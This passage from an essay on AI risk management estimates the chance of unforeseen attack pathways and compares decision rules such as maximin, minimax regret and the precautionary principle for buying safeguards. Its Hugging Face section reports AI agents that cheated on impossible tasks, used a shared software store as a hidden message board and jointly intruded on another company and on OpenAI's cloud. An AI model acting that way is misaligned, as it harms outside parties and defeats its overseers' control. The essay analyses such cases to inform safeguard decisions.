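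The 2025 policy had one good protection against wishful thinking. It treated doubt as a reason to apply the safeguards, so Anthropic could not avoid them by leaving the question open. Such a rule works only while the company can afford the safeguards it triggers.

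## Can the chance of an unlisted pathway be estimated?

A buyer can't use the break-even rule without a probability to put into it. In the running example, unlisted attacks must add about 1.2 percentage points to the listed 0.5% before the general safeguard pays for itself. The buyer only needs an estimate good enough to tell whether the chance of an unlisted attack is above or below 1.2%.

Statisticians, philosophers and insurers have all had to estimate the chance of things nobody has seen yet. Four of their methods might help here, but each depends on an assumption that is harder to defend for AI.

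### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's reasoning is correct. The authors may have made a mistake, and the chance of that is probably much higher than one in a billion. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

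P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the chance of X if A is true. Say there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The second half of the formula comes to one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

Assuming a 1% chance of a mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time they give a drug, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues recommend separately assessing the theory behind an argument, the model built on it and the calculations. If these have a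 99%, 95% and 99% chance of being sound, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 93%.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Human reasoning isn't that reliable, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physicists made a mistake.

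A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report concluded. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but correcting an estimate of one in a billion could raise it far more than lower it. Their method is therefore most useful for challenging claims that something is practically impossible, and it makes little difference to an estimate of 10%.

Suppose an AI developer's analysts put the chance of an unlisted attack at 0.01%, and the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that they have missed something important. If the chance of an attack when they have missed something is 1%, the total chance is about 0.1%, and the buyer should keep the $5 billion. If it is 20%, the total is about 2%, and the buyer should spend the money. The decision depends on the chance of an attack if the analysts are wrong, which their analysis can't estimate.

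A second argument would help if it were independent of the first. If each had a 10% chance of being flawed, there would be a 1% chance that both were, and a 20% risk when both were flawed would add only 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. But two teams that start from the same list of threats will tend to miss the same threats.

### Counting past incidents

While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on how to estimate the chance that the next item in a series will be of a kind nobody has seen before. If there have been n incidents, and n₁ of them were the only one of their type, the Good-Turing estimate is

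chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ n₁ / n.

If 4 of 20 recorded incidents are the only one of their type, the estimated chance that the next incident will be a new type is 20%. If someone read the 20 reports in random order, the last one would describe a new type only if it were one of those 4, which has a chance of 4 in 20. The chance is nearly the same for the twenty-first incident.

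The buyer could apply this to the running example by assuming that 20% of attacks will be of new types and that the other 80% account for the 0.5%. New types then add about 0.13 percentage points, far short of the 1.2 needed. They would have to make up about 70% of all attacks before the general safeguard was worth buying.

This estimate is less precise than it looks because it depends on what the analyst counts as a type. It is 100% if every detail matters, since all 20 incidents are then one of a kind, and zero if the analyst files them all under "misuse". The method also assumes that future incidents will come from the same distribution as past ones, but new models can do things that old ones couldn't. Small incidents may also be a poor guide to catastrophes, which could need quite different abilities.

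A new type of incident may already be listed in a threat model. Good-Turing would count the Atlanta car bomb as new, although insurers have already estimated its cost, because the method uses only observed incidents. If the threat models are any good, the share of attacks that are of unlisted types should be smaller than the share that are of types nobody has seen.

The rule of three applies when the disaster has never happened. If each trial has a chance p of disaster, the chance of getting through n trials safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper limit. If 300 patients take a drug and none suffers liver damage, the true rate is probably below 1%.

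In the four years since ChatGPT came out, AI has not caused a $1 trillion disaster. Four years is too few for the shortcut to be accurate, but the full formula gives an upper limit of 53% on the yearly chance of such a disaster. It would take about 176 years without one to bring the limit down to 1.7%.

An analyst can get a lower figure by counting model releases instead of years. After 200 releases without a disaster, the upper limit is 1.5% per release. But if companies release 20 models a year, that still allows a 26% chance of disaster each year. The calculation also treats all 200 models as equally dangerous, when the worry is that the next one will be more dangerous than the last. And because the rule gives only an upper limit, the true chance could be zero, so a buyer who treats 53% as an estimate could spend far too much.

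### Asking experts

Toby Ord, the first author of *Probing the Improbable*, has also estimated the danger from unknown causes directly. In a table from his book *The Precipice*, reproduced in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, he gives "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) in the next hundred years. He gives engineered pandemics the same chance and AI with the wrong goals about 1 in 10. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he warns that the numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude and are not precise or completely objective.

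A 1 in 30 chance spread evenly over the century is about 0.03% a year. That is far below 1.2%, but Ord is estimating the chance of a far larger loss than $1,000 billion. His figure also covers every kind of human activity, and an AI developer's safeguard would help with only some of them. A buyer therefore can't simply use his figure in the running example.

*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* describes a trend that gives a reason to take unknown dangers seriously. Dangers that have always existed, like asteroids, seem very unlikely to wipe out humanity in any given century. Those that arose in the twentieth century look more likely to, and the most likely of all depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. If the trend continues, some of the worst dangers are still undiscovered. The trend is suggestive, but it may partly reflect the fact that people often overestimate a new danger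 before they have studied it. Some early fears about nuclear war, for example, turned out to be unfounded.

Carpenter and colleagues want experts to do something more structured than name a figure. One group writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, including who does what, where, and which event the outcome turns on. A separate group, experienced in insurance, estimates how often such a thing would happen and what it would cost. The first group then writes another story, and so on. The expected yearly loss is the sum

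λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + …,

where λ is the expected number of times a year that each catastrophe happens and ξ is its average cost. Three stories with rates of 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, and a loss of $1,000 billion each, add up to $3.5 billion a year. The paper also calculates what an analyst loses by skipping the exercise. Someone who would have picked up only 40% of this risk anyway underestimates the yearly loss by $2.1 billion.

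Keeping the two groups separate matters because writing a frightening story can lead someone to overestimate its chances. An underwriter who didn't write it can look for the step that wouldn't work. Few AI companies seem to do anything this thorough. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

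However, the method turns unlisted attacks into listed ones without estimating the chance of an unlisted attack. Carpenter and colleagues leave any attacks that are still unlisted out of their model. They worry that people who have written many stories may become overconfident about these remaining attacks. They also point out that an AI system with bad intentions might deliberately choose an attack people haven't imagined.

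A team could get some idea of the risk from unlisted pathways by tracking how much each round of new stories adds to its estimate. If the first round adds 0.4 percentage points, the second 0.2 and the third 0.1, and the halving continues, all later rounds together will add another 0.1. But the additions may be shrinking only because the team is running out of ideas. A useful check would be to have a second team, with different backgrounds, start from scratch and see how many of its stories the first team missed.

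### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how this happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of events that would have been very hard to predict in detail.

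OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's designers had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Those agents began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

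The agents seem mainly to have wanted to know how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company to get round a check that OpenAI hadn't switched on.

Whether anyone had already listed this route depends on how broadly it is described. Most developers' frameworks already covered cyberattacks, and Meta's had included a section on loss of control since April. Researchers had also known for years about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI's technical report on the incident refers to the company's work on the problem from a decade ago. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions Anthropic's reports of agents that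 escaped their isolated test environments to cheat, and dozens of further incidents that METR documented across the major companies.

Hacking and cheating were familiar dangers, but someone could have listed both without thinking of 700 agents that divided up the work. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that attackers' attention will be as limited as a human's.

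A broad description such as "an agent may break out in order to cheat" is enough to justify a general safeguard, such as monitoring everything the agents do. OpenAI needed the more detailed description to think of a targeted safeguard, such as stopping agents from leaving each other notes in the software store.

By July, some of OpenAI's staff had that description. Agents had started leaving notes for one another in May, and later that month an internal team saw them using the message board and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents that were using the store as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity brought the store down. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave notes.

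OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood why the message board mattered. By the petroleum industry's definition, this was an unknown risk, although individuals had seen the signs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Better communication inside the company might have helped more than any estimate of unknown risks.

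Of the four methods, the rule of three would have done worst. If OpenAI had already run 30,000 agents without an attack on an outside company, the rule would have put the chance at no more than 1 in 10,000 per agent, so another 30,000 agents should have produced at most about three attackers. About 700 actually took part, because the agents weren't independent trials. Once one found a way forward, it told the others. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in.

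The Good-Turing estimate would have depended on how the analyst defined the categories. The intrusion was one of many cases of "agent escapes in order to cheat", but the first case of "agents organise an attack together".

The allowance for flawed arguments looks better. Suppose engineers had estimated a one-in-a-million chance of a breakout if the barriers worked as designed. Someone who allowed a 5% chance of an undiscovered flaw, and a 10% chance that the agents would find and use it, would have got 0.5%, which is five thousand times as high. The agents did find several unknown flaws. Sensible inputs are easy to choose in hindsight, but even cautious ones would have shown that the chance of an undiscovered flaw mattered more than the engineers' figure.

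Scenario writers could have imagined this incident in advance, since its elements were available. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. But underwriters might well have dismissed the scenario. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other models. If these three were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. An underwriter would be right to give any one detailed story a low probability, but the buyer needs the total probability of all such stories, and there may be hundreds of others that are just as unlikely and just as harmful.

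### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restricting AI models, think governments should ignore such estimates. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is about human extinction, but much of it applies to any unprecedented AI disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster needs either similar past events or a reliable theory to convince a sceptic. Astronomers have both for asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI progresses or how governments will respond to it. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

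People's intuitive estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. Among people with a strong record of forecasting other events, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the high end of the experts and the low end of the forecasters at a factor of at least 100. In the earlier table of general safeguards, changing the estimate by a factor of 100 is enough to move spending from nothing to $35 billion.

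Forecasters' track records don't show whom to believe about rare risks, because they contain too few rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

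They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a number nobody can justify. Their argument therefore applies to a government ordering a developer to spend $5 billion, but mostly not to a developer deciding whether to spend its own money. Extinction is the hardest case to forecast. Smaller AI incidents do happen, so forecasters can check their predictions of how many will occur next year.

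The usual reply is that a buyer who refuses to estimate the chance still acts as if it had some value. Someone who accepts the other figures in the running example but turns down the general safeguard acts as if unlisted attacks add less than 1.2 points. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to draw on, but NASA still had to launch or wait. The paper argues that people have to use rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, which is hard to defend without some idea of how large the risk already is.

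This reply shows that refusing to estimate isn't neutral, but not that anyone's estimate is accurate. Turning down the safeguard also doesn't always reveal a belief about the chance of attack, because the buyer may doubt that the safeguard would remove 30% of the loss. Some decision rules don't use probabilities at all.

Rough estimates are enough for some decisions. Suppose we can conclude only that the chance of an unlisted attack is between 0.2% and 20%. A general safeguard that costs $50 million and removes 5% of the loss breaks even at 0.1%, so it is worth buying anywhere in that range. One that costs $100 billion and removes 30% breaks even at 33%, which is above the range, so it isn't worth buying. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of possible risks, though they also want those policies to be helpful if the risk is negligible.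 The $5 billion safeguard breaks even at 1.2%, which is well inside the range, and none of the four methods can narrow the range enough to show whether it is worth buying.

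## Which decision rule applies when the probabilities are missing?

A buyer who knows only that the chance of an unlisted attack is between 0.2% and 20% might stop looking for a better figure and use a rule that doesn't need one. Decision theorists designed several such rules for cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for the milder problem in which people know a range for the probability.

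The running example fits into a small table. Each figure is the total loss in billions of dollars, which is the price of any safeguard plus the damage from any attack.

| Choice | No attack | Attack by the listed route | Attack by an unlisted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Targeted safeguard | 1 | 201 | 1,001 |
| General safeguard | 5 | 705 | 705 |

For example, if the listed attack comes, a buyer with the targeted safeguard has paid $1 billion for it and loses another $200 billion, the 20% of the damage that the safeguard doesn't prevent.

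### Worst cases and regrets

Under maximin, the best-known rule, a buyer picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome costs $1,000 billion with no safeguard, $1,001 billion with the targeted safeguard and $705 billion with the general safeguard, so the buyer picks the general safeguard. If it weren't for sale, the buyer would do nothing, because the worst outcome with the targeted safeguard is $1 billion worse, even though that safeguard would save $799 billion in a listed attack.

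Under the minimax regret rule, the buyer asks how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice would have been. In a listed attack, the best choice is the targeted safeguard, with a loss of $201 billion. A buyer with the general safeguard loses $705 billion, so the regret is $504 billion.

| Choice | No attack | Listed route | Unlisted route | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
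| Do nothing | 0 | 799 | 295 | 799 |
| Targeted safeguard | 1 | 0 | 296 | 296 |
| General safeguard | 5 | 504 | 0 | 504 |

The smallest of the greatest regrets is 296, so this buyer picks the targeted safeguard.

A buyer who does have probabilities can compare expected losses. If q is the chance of a listed attack and u the chance of an unlisted one, the expected loss in billions is

targeted: 1 + 200q + 1,000u

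general: 5 + 700q + 700u.

With q at 1%, these come to 3 + 1,000u and 12 + 700u. The general safeguard is better only if u is more than 3%.

Some people suggest treating every outcome as equally likely when there is no information about probabilities. With three equally likely columns, the targeted safeguard has an average loss of $401 billion and the general one $472 billion. If the last column is split into unlisted attacks by people and unlisted attacks by AI systems, there are four equally likely columns, and the averages become $551 billion and $530 billion. The general safeguard now has the lower average loss, although only the labels have changed, which supports Sunstein's objection that this rule is arbitrary.

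The buyer could also buy both safeguards instead of choosing one. This costs $6 billion and leaves a total loss of $146 billion in a listed attack and $706 billion in an unlisted one. The greatest regret is $6 billion, the money wasted if no attack comes, so a buyer who wants to minimise regret buys both. On expected loss, with q still at 1%, buying both beats the targeted safeguard alone if u is above about 1.5%. A strict follower of maximin still buys only the general safeguard, because its worst outcome is a loss of $705 billion, compared with $706 billion for buying both. That choice is hard to defend, because it gives up $559 billion of protection against a listed attack to save $1 billion in an unlisted one.

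Philosophers disagree about which rule is the cautious one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, while Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst case. In this example, the choice between the rules matters much less if the buyer can have both safeguards.

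### Working with a range

When the buyer has a range of probabilities, discarding it seems wasteful. The buyer can calculate the expected loss for each probability in the range rather than choosing just one. Theorists call this using imprecise probabilities.

Suppose the chance of a listed attack is 0.5%, as before, and the chance of an unlisted one is between 0.2% and 20%. The expected loss is between $4 billion and $202 billion with the targeted safeguard alone, and between $8.1 billion and $146.7 billion with both. Neither choice is better across the whole range. An optimist who looks only at the low end buys the targeted safeguard alone, and a pessimist who looks only at the high end buys both. A buyer can also take a weighted average of the two ends, and buying both is then better if the high end gets more than about 7% of the weight.

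Robust decision making starts from the choices people could make and looks for the conditions in which each one fails. Robert Lempert and others developed it at RAND, where researchers had argued in the 1980s about the use of detailed computer models of war that couldn't predict a real one. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The people involved set out their goals, their options, what they are unsure about, and a model that connects these.
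2. Analysts use a computer to try each option in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. They search the results for conditions in which an option does badly, a step that *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* calls scenario discovery.
4. They compare how the options do on different goals.
5. They redesign the options and repeat the process until one does acceptably well across many futures.

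A very small version of this can be done by hand. Suppose the buyer already has the targeted safeguard and is unsure how likely an unlisted attack is and how much of the loss the general safeguard would prevent. The table shows the average net saving, in billions of dollars, from adding the general safeguard.

| Chance of an unlisted attack | Removes 10% | Removes 30% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
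| 0.2% | −4.7 | −4.1 | −3.5 |
| 2% | −2.9 | +1.3 | +5.5 |
| 20% | +15.1 | +55.3 | +95.5 |

The plan to buy fails if unlisted attacks are very unlikely, or if they are fairly unlikely and the safeguard is weak. The buyer can try to improve the plan by choosing precautions that do some good even if they fail in their main purpose, as Chisholm and Clarke recommend. Stronger security around a model's weights, for instance, also protects the company's trade secrets. If that protection were worth $3 billion, the safeguard would in effect cost $2 billion, and every figure in the middle row would be positive.

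Mengesha wants AI companies to plan this way. Otherwise, he expects either gridlock, because people can't agree on a forecast, or plans that fail when the forecast is wrong. He lists futures that wouldn't clearly trigger company policies, such as a cyberattack that spreads until it disables safety systems in biology laboratories, or a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that such methods can also help experts, officials and the public talk to one another again. That seems plausible, since two people who disagree about the rows of the table can still agree that a $2 billion safeguard is worth having.

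But analysts still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and how much a failure in one of them matters. The buyer in the small example loses money in four of the nine original cells, but that doesn't mean the chance of a loss is four in nine. Someone selling the safeguard could add a row for 40%, and a buyer who didn't want to pay for it could add one for 0.01%.

### The precautionary principle

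Governments have often dealt with missing probabilities by appealing to the precautionary principle, usually summarised as "better safe than sorry". Of its many versions, the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration only rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, and it doesn't settle whether a $5 billion safeguard is cost-effective.

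The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact version in 2006. He imagines a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, most people would take the second. Gardiner thinks maximin is sensible in cases like this, and borrows from John Rawls to say when it applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions:

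- People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The choices that maximin rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

The general safeguard doesn't fit the conditions well. A range of 0.2% to 20% is poor information, but it is some information. A government might not care much about $5 billion compared with a loss of $1,000 billion, but a company might. The third condition also implies that the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and a loss of $705 billion isn't. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, but people insure a house so that they can afford to rebuild it, whereas the general safeguard would leave most of the loss in place.

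The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because it is unclear how a threat that nobody has described could be credible. David Resnik's version of the principle allows people to argue for a threat's plausibility by analogy. A buyer could point to the Hugging Face intrusion and argue that developers who have been surprised once may be surprised again. But Sunstein points out that someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged it very improbable. People who use Gardiner's rule therefore still need rough probabilities to decide which threats it covers.

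Sunstein, a legal scholar, has both attacked and defended precaution. *The Paralyzing Principle* argued that people who tried to take precautions against everything could do nothing, because there are risks on every side. A few years later, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) accepted precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic, partly because politicians tend to delay when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) called maximin generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but made exceptions, including for cases where nobody can assign probabilities.

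In his 2024 article, Sunstein says maximin makes sense when the worst case under one choice is much worse than under the other, the possible gains are fairly similar, and following the rule doesn't bring extremely large losses. Suppose a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. A regulator who followed maximin would ban it to avoid losing $10 million. Sunstein would probably allow it, because banning it would mean giving up a large possible gain to avoid a minor harm.

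The general safeguard does better on these conditions than on Gardiner's, because it reduces the worst loss by $295 billion for a cost of $5 billion. The same is not true of a much more drastic precaution. If a developer could prevent every attack by abandoning its model, but the world would lose $700 billion in benefits, the worst case would be a loss of $700 billion, compared with $705 billion under the safeguard. A strict follower of maximin would therefore abandon the model even if the chance of an attack were one in a million. Gardiner and Sunstein can both reject that choice, since people care about $700 billion in benefits.

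Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of a technology for which maximin is appropriate. He requires a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, and cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equally bad. But regulators who accept a probability close to 10% don't need maximin, because at 10% the general safeguard saves $30 billion on average and costs $5 billion. Maximin would change their decision only if they thought the probability was below 1.7% or refused to estimate it, and then they would have to explain why the risk was still nontrivial.

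Regulators also have to decide how many releases to judge at once. Releases that each add little danger can together add a lot, like the twenty unlikely attacks in the earlier example. Vredenburgh shows that the precautionary principle can require caution about the whole set of releases while permitting each one, and the principle includes no rule for deciding whether to judge them together or separately. She doubts that politicians, who have been short-sighted about climate change, will judge them together. A buyer who uses expected loss can make the same mistake by comparing the whole $5 billion with the danger from one model, but can correct it by counting the danger from every model the safeguard would cover.

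A buyer can also give extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a dislike of risk justifies the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does, and describes versions of the principle that give the worst case more weight without ignoring other outcomes. This buyer might pay for the general safeguard when the chance of an attack is a little under 1.7%, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

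### When the table lacks columns

All these rules require a complete table, but buyers leave out any possibility they are unaware of. The column for an unlisted attack partly fixes this by covering anything the buyer hasn't thought of, but its entries are guesses. An unlisted attack could cost $10 billion or $10 trillion, and the general safeguard might remove nearly all of the loss or none. Maximin is especially unreliable here, even though it seems like the natural rule for people who know little, because a buyer can't find the worst outcome in a table that omits it.

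The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that people who discover a missing column should make room for it by shrinking all the old probabilities in proportion. Suppose a buyer has only two columns, with a 99.5% chance of no attack and a 0.5% chance of the listed attack. Someone then describes a new attack, and the buyer gives it a 1% chance. The old chances become 98.505% and 0.495%, so no attack is still 199 times as likely as the listed attack.

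The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery may also change what people think about the old possibilities. This seems right. An analyst who first learned from the Hugging Face intrusion that hundreds of AI agents can divide up an attack should add a column for such attacks, and probably also raise the estimate for ordinary cyberattacks that one agent could carry out.

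Neither approach gives the buyer a way to decide what to do before the discovery. Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that people who have often met surprises can expect more of them, even without knowing what they will be. They therefore defend the rule of thumb that people should avoid choices that leave them especially open to unpleasant surprises. For an AI developer, this favours decisions it can reverse, such as not publishing a model's weights. The rule gives a reason to include the extra column but no figure to put in it, so a developer still has to decide how much to give up to keep its decisions reversible.

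### Spending without limit

A buyer who ignores probabilities has trouble knowing when to stop spending. In the running example, a buyer following maximin would pay up to $300 billion for the general safeguard, because it reduces the worst loss by that amount. A buyer who minimises regret and can also have the targeted safeguard would pay up to $150 billion. Both limits would be the same even if the chance of an attack were one in a billion. A buyer who wants the lowest expected loss and puts the chance of an unlisted attack at 2% would pay only about $6.3 billion to add the general safeguard. Imagining a disaster ten times as large would raise the first two limits to about $3,000 billion and $1,500 billion, even without new evidence.

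Expected loss has this problem too. If the possible loss is a million billion dollars, the general safeguard breaks even at a chance of about one in 60,000, which few people can distinguish from one in six million. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in God. The usual reply to Pascal is that God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Neil Manson similarly objects to extreme precaution because a precaution might also lead to a catastrophe.

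Maximin also works poorly when a society faces more than one catastrophe. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many hazards of unknown probability, along with less severe but still very bad ones that are up to 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on one hazard of unknown probability and have nothing left to address the likely ones.

The United States came closer to this than most countries after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculated in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that by 2009 it was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks. They generously assumed that this money removed 45% of the risk, then used the running example's break-even formula to find how many attacks would have to occur each year without the extra security to justify its cost.

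| Damage from each attack | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $200 billion, about the cost of 11 September | About one a year |
| $1 trillion | One every six years |
| $5 trillion | One every thirty years |

The actual record was very different. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) counted 54 cases in the twelve years after 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total. Some plots would have done more damage without the extra security, but most were small, and many of the plotters were incompetent. Mueller and Stewart also considered secret plots and terrorists whom security might have deterred, and found little reason to think that either would account for the difference.

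They blame much of the waste on officials who considered how bad an attack could be but ignored how likely it was. When choosing which places to protect, the Department of Homeland Security often scored vulnerability and consequences out of 80 and the likelihood of an attack out of 20, then added the scores. A vulnerable and important building could therefore get protection even if it had no chance of being attacked. Multiplying the scores would have given that building a total of zero.

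This is a good warning for people who want to spend billions on safeguards against unlisted AI attacks, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. At $1 trillion, the chance needed to justify US homeland security was about 17% a year, ten times the general safeguard's 1.7%. Mueller and Stewart could also look at decades of terrorist attacks, while AI systems change so quickly that last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's. Their method carries over best. In the years after 2001, officials could have asked how many attacks they would have to prevent to justify the spending, and learned a great deal from the answer even without a good forecast.

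Mueller and Stewart don't object to general safeguards as such. They prefer the FBI's counterterrorism work to full-body scanners at airports, because scanners help only with hijackings and bombs carried onto aircraft, while FBI agents can investigate any kind of plot and move to a new threat when one appears. Assuming this work removes 90% of the risk, spending $3 billion a year on it is justified if there would otherwise be one attack like 11 September every sixty years.

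### When a safeguard does the damage

Safeguards can also cause unintended harm. Because of longer queues at American airports, some travellers drove instead of taking short flights, and driving is much more dangerous. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate of at least 500 extra road deaths a year. For comparison, they estimate that Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001.

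When a precaution could itself cause harm, maximin can favour not taking it. Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Adding an iron compound might save it, but the lake might also recover without help or die in either case, and the iron would harm animals that drink the water. The worst outcome is a dead lake with iron in it, so a follower of maximin adds nothing. Someone minimising regret adds the iron, because the greatest regret would be to lose a lake that the iron could have saved.

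The AI buyer's table also needs a column for harm caused by the safeguard, because people who propose a general safeguard against unforeseen attacks should expect it to have unforeseen problems too. Suppose the general safeguard monitors everything a company's models do, and an attacker could take it over and use its access to cause the full $1,000 billion loss. The safeguard's worst outcome is then $1,005 billion, compared with $1,000 billion for doing nothing, so a buyer who follows maximin does nothing. For a buyer who already has the targeted safeguard and puts the listed attack at 0.5% and unlisted attacks at 2%, adding the general safeguard saves an average of $1.3 billion after its cost. A 0.13% chance that the safeguard itself causes the disaster is enough to cancel that saving.

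Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument, that safety measures can raise the danger by working for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall from a height that could kill her instead of one that would break a few bones. It would therefore be kinder to refuse. They argue that the same is true of AI if four things are true:

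- A serious failure is certain to happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

Suppose that AI without a safeguard fails early and does $100 billion of damage, while AI with one keeps working until it can do $1,000 billion of damage. If failure is certain in both cases, the safeguard adds $900 billion of damage. If the safeguard might prevent failure permanently, it is worth having only if the chance of that is above 90%.

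Almost everything depends on whether failure is certain. In the running example, even the most pessimistic estimate leaves about an 80% chance of no attack. Cappelen and his co-authors could answer that small chances build up, and a 5% chance each year becomes a 92% chance over fifty years. They also argue that safety measures depend on fallible people and that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. These are reasons to doubt that anyone can prevent failure forever, but a safeguard can be useful without doing so. They recognise that a climber can have a net as well as chalk, though they think this reply has serious problems too. A filter that lets a company release its next model sooner is more like chalk, while a plan for restoring hospital computers after an attack is more like a net, because it reduces the damage without obviously helping anyone build a more powerful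 model first.

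## Is it better to pay now or to wait for the pathway to become clear?

The buyer could wait a year before deciding on the $5 billion general safeguard, in the hope that researchers work out how the attack would happen and that the $1 billion targeted safeguard is enough. But the attack could come during that year.

### What waiting is worth

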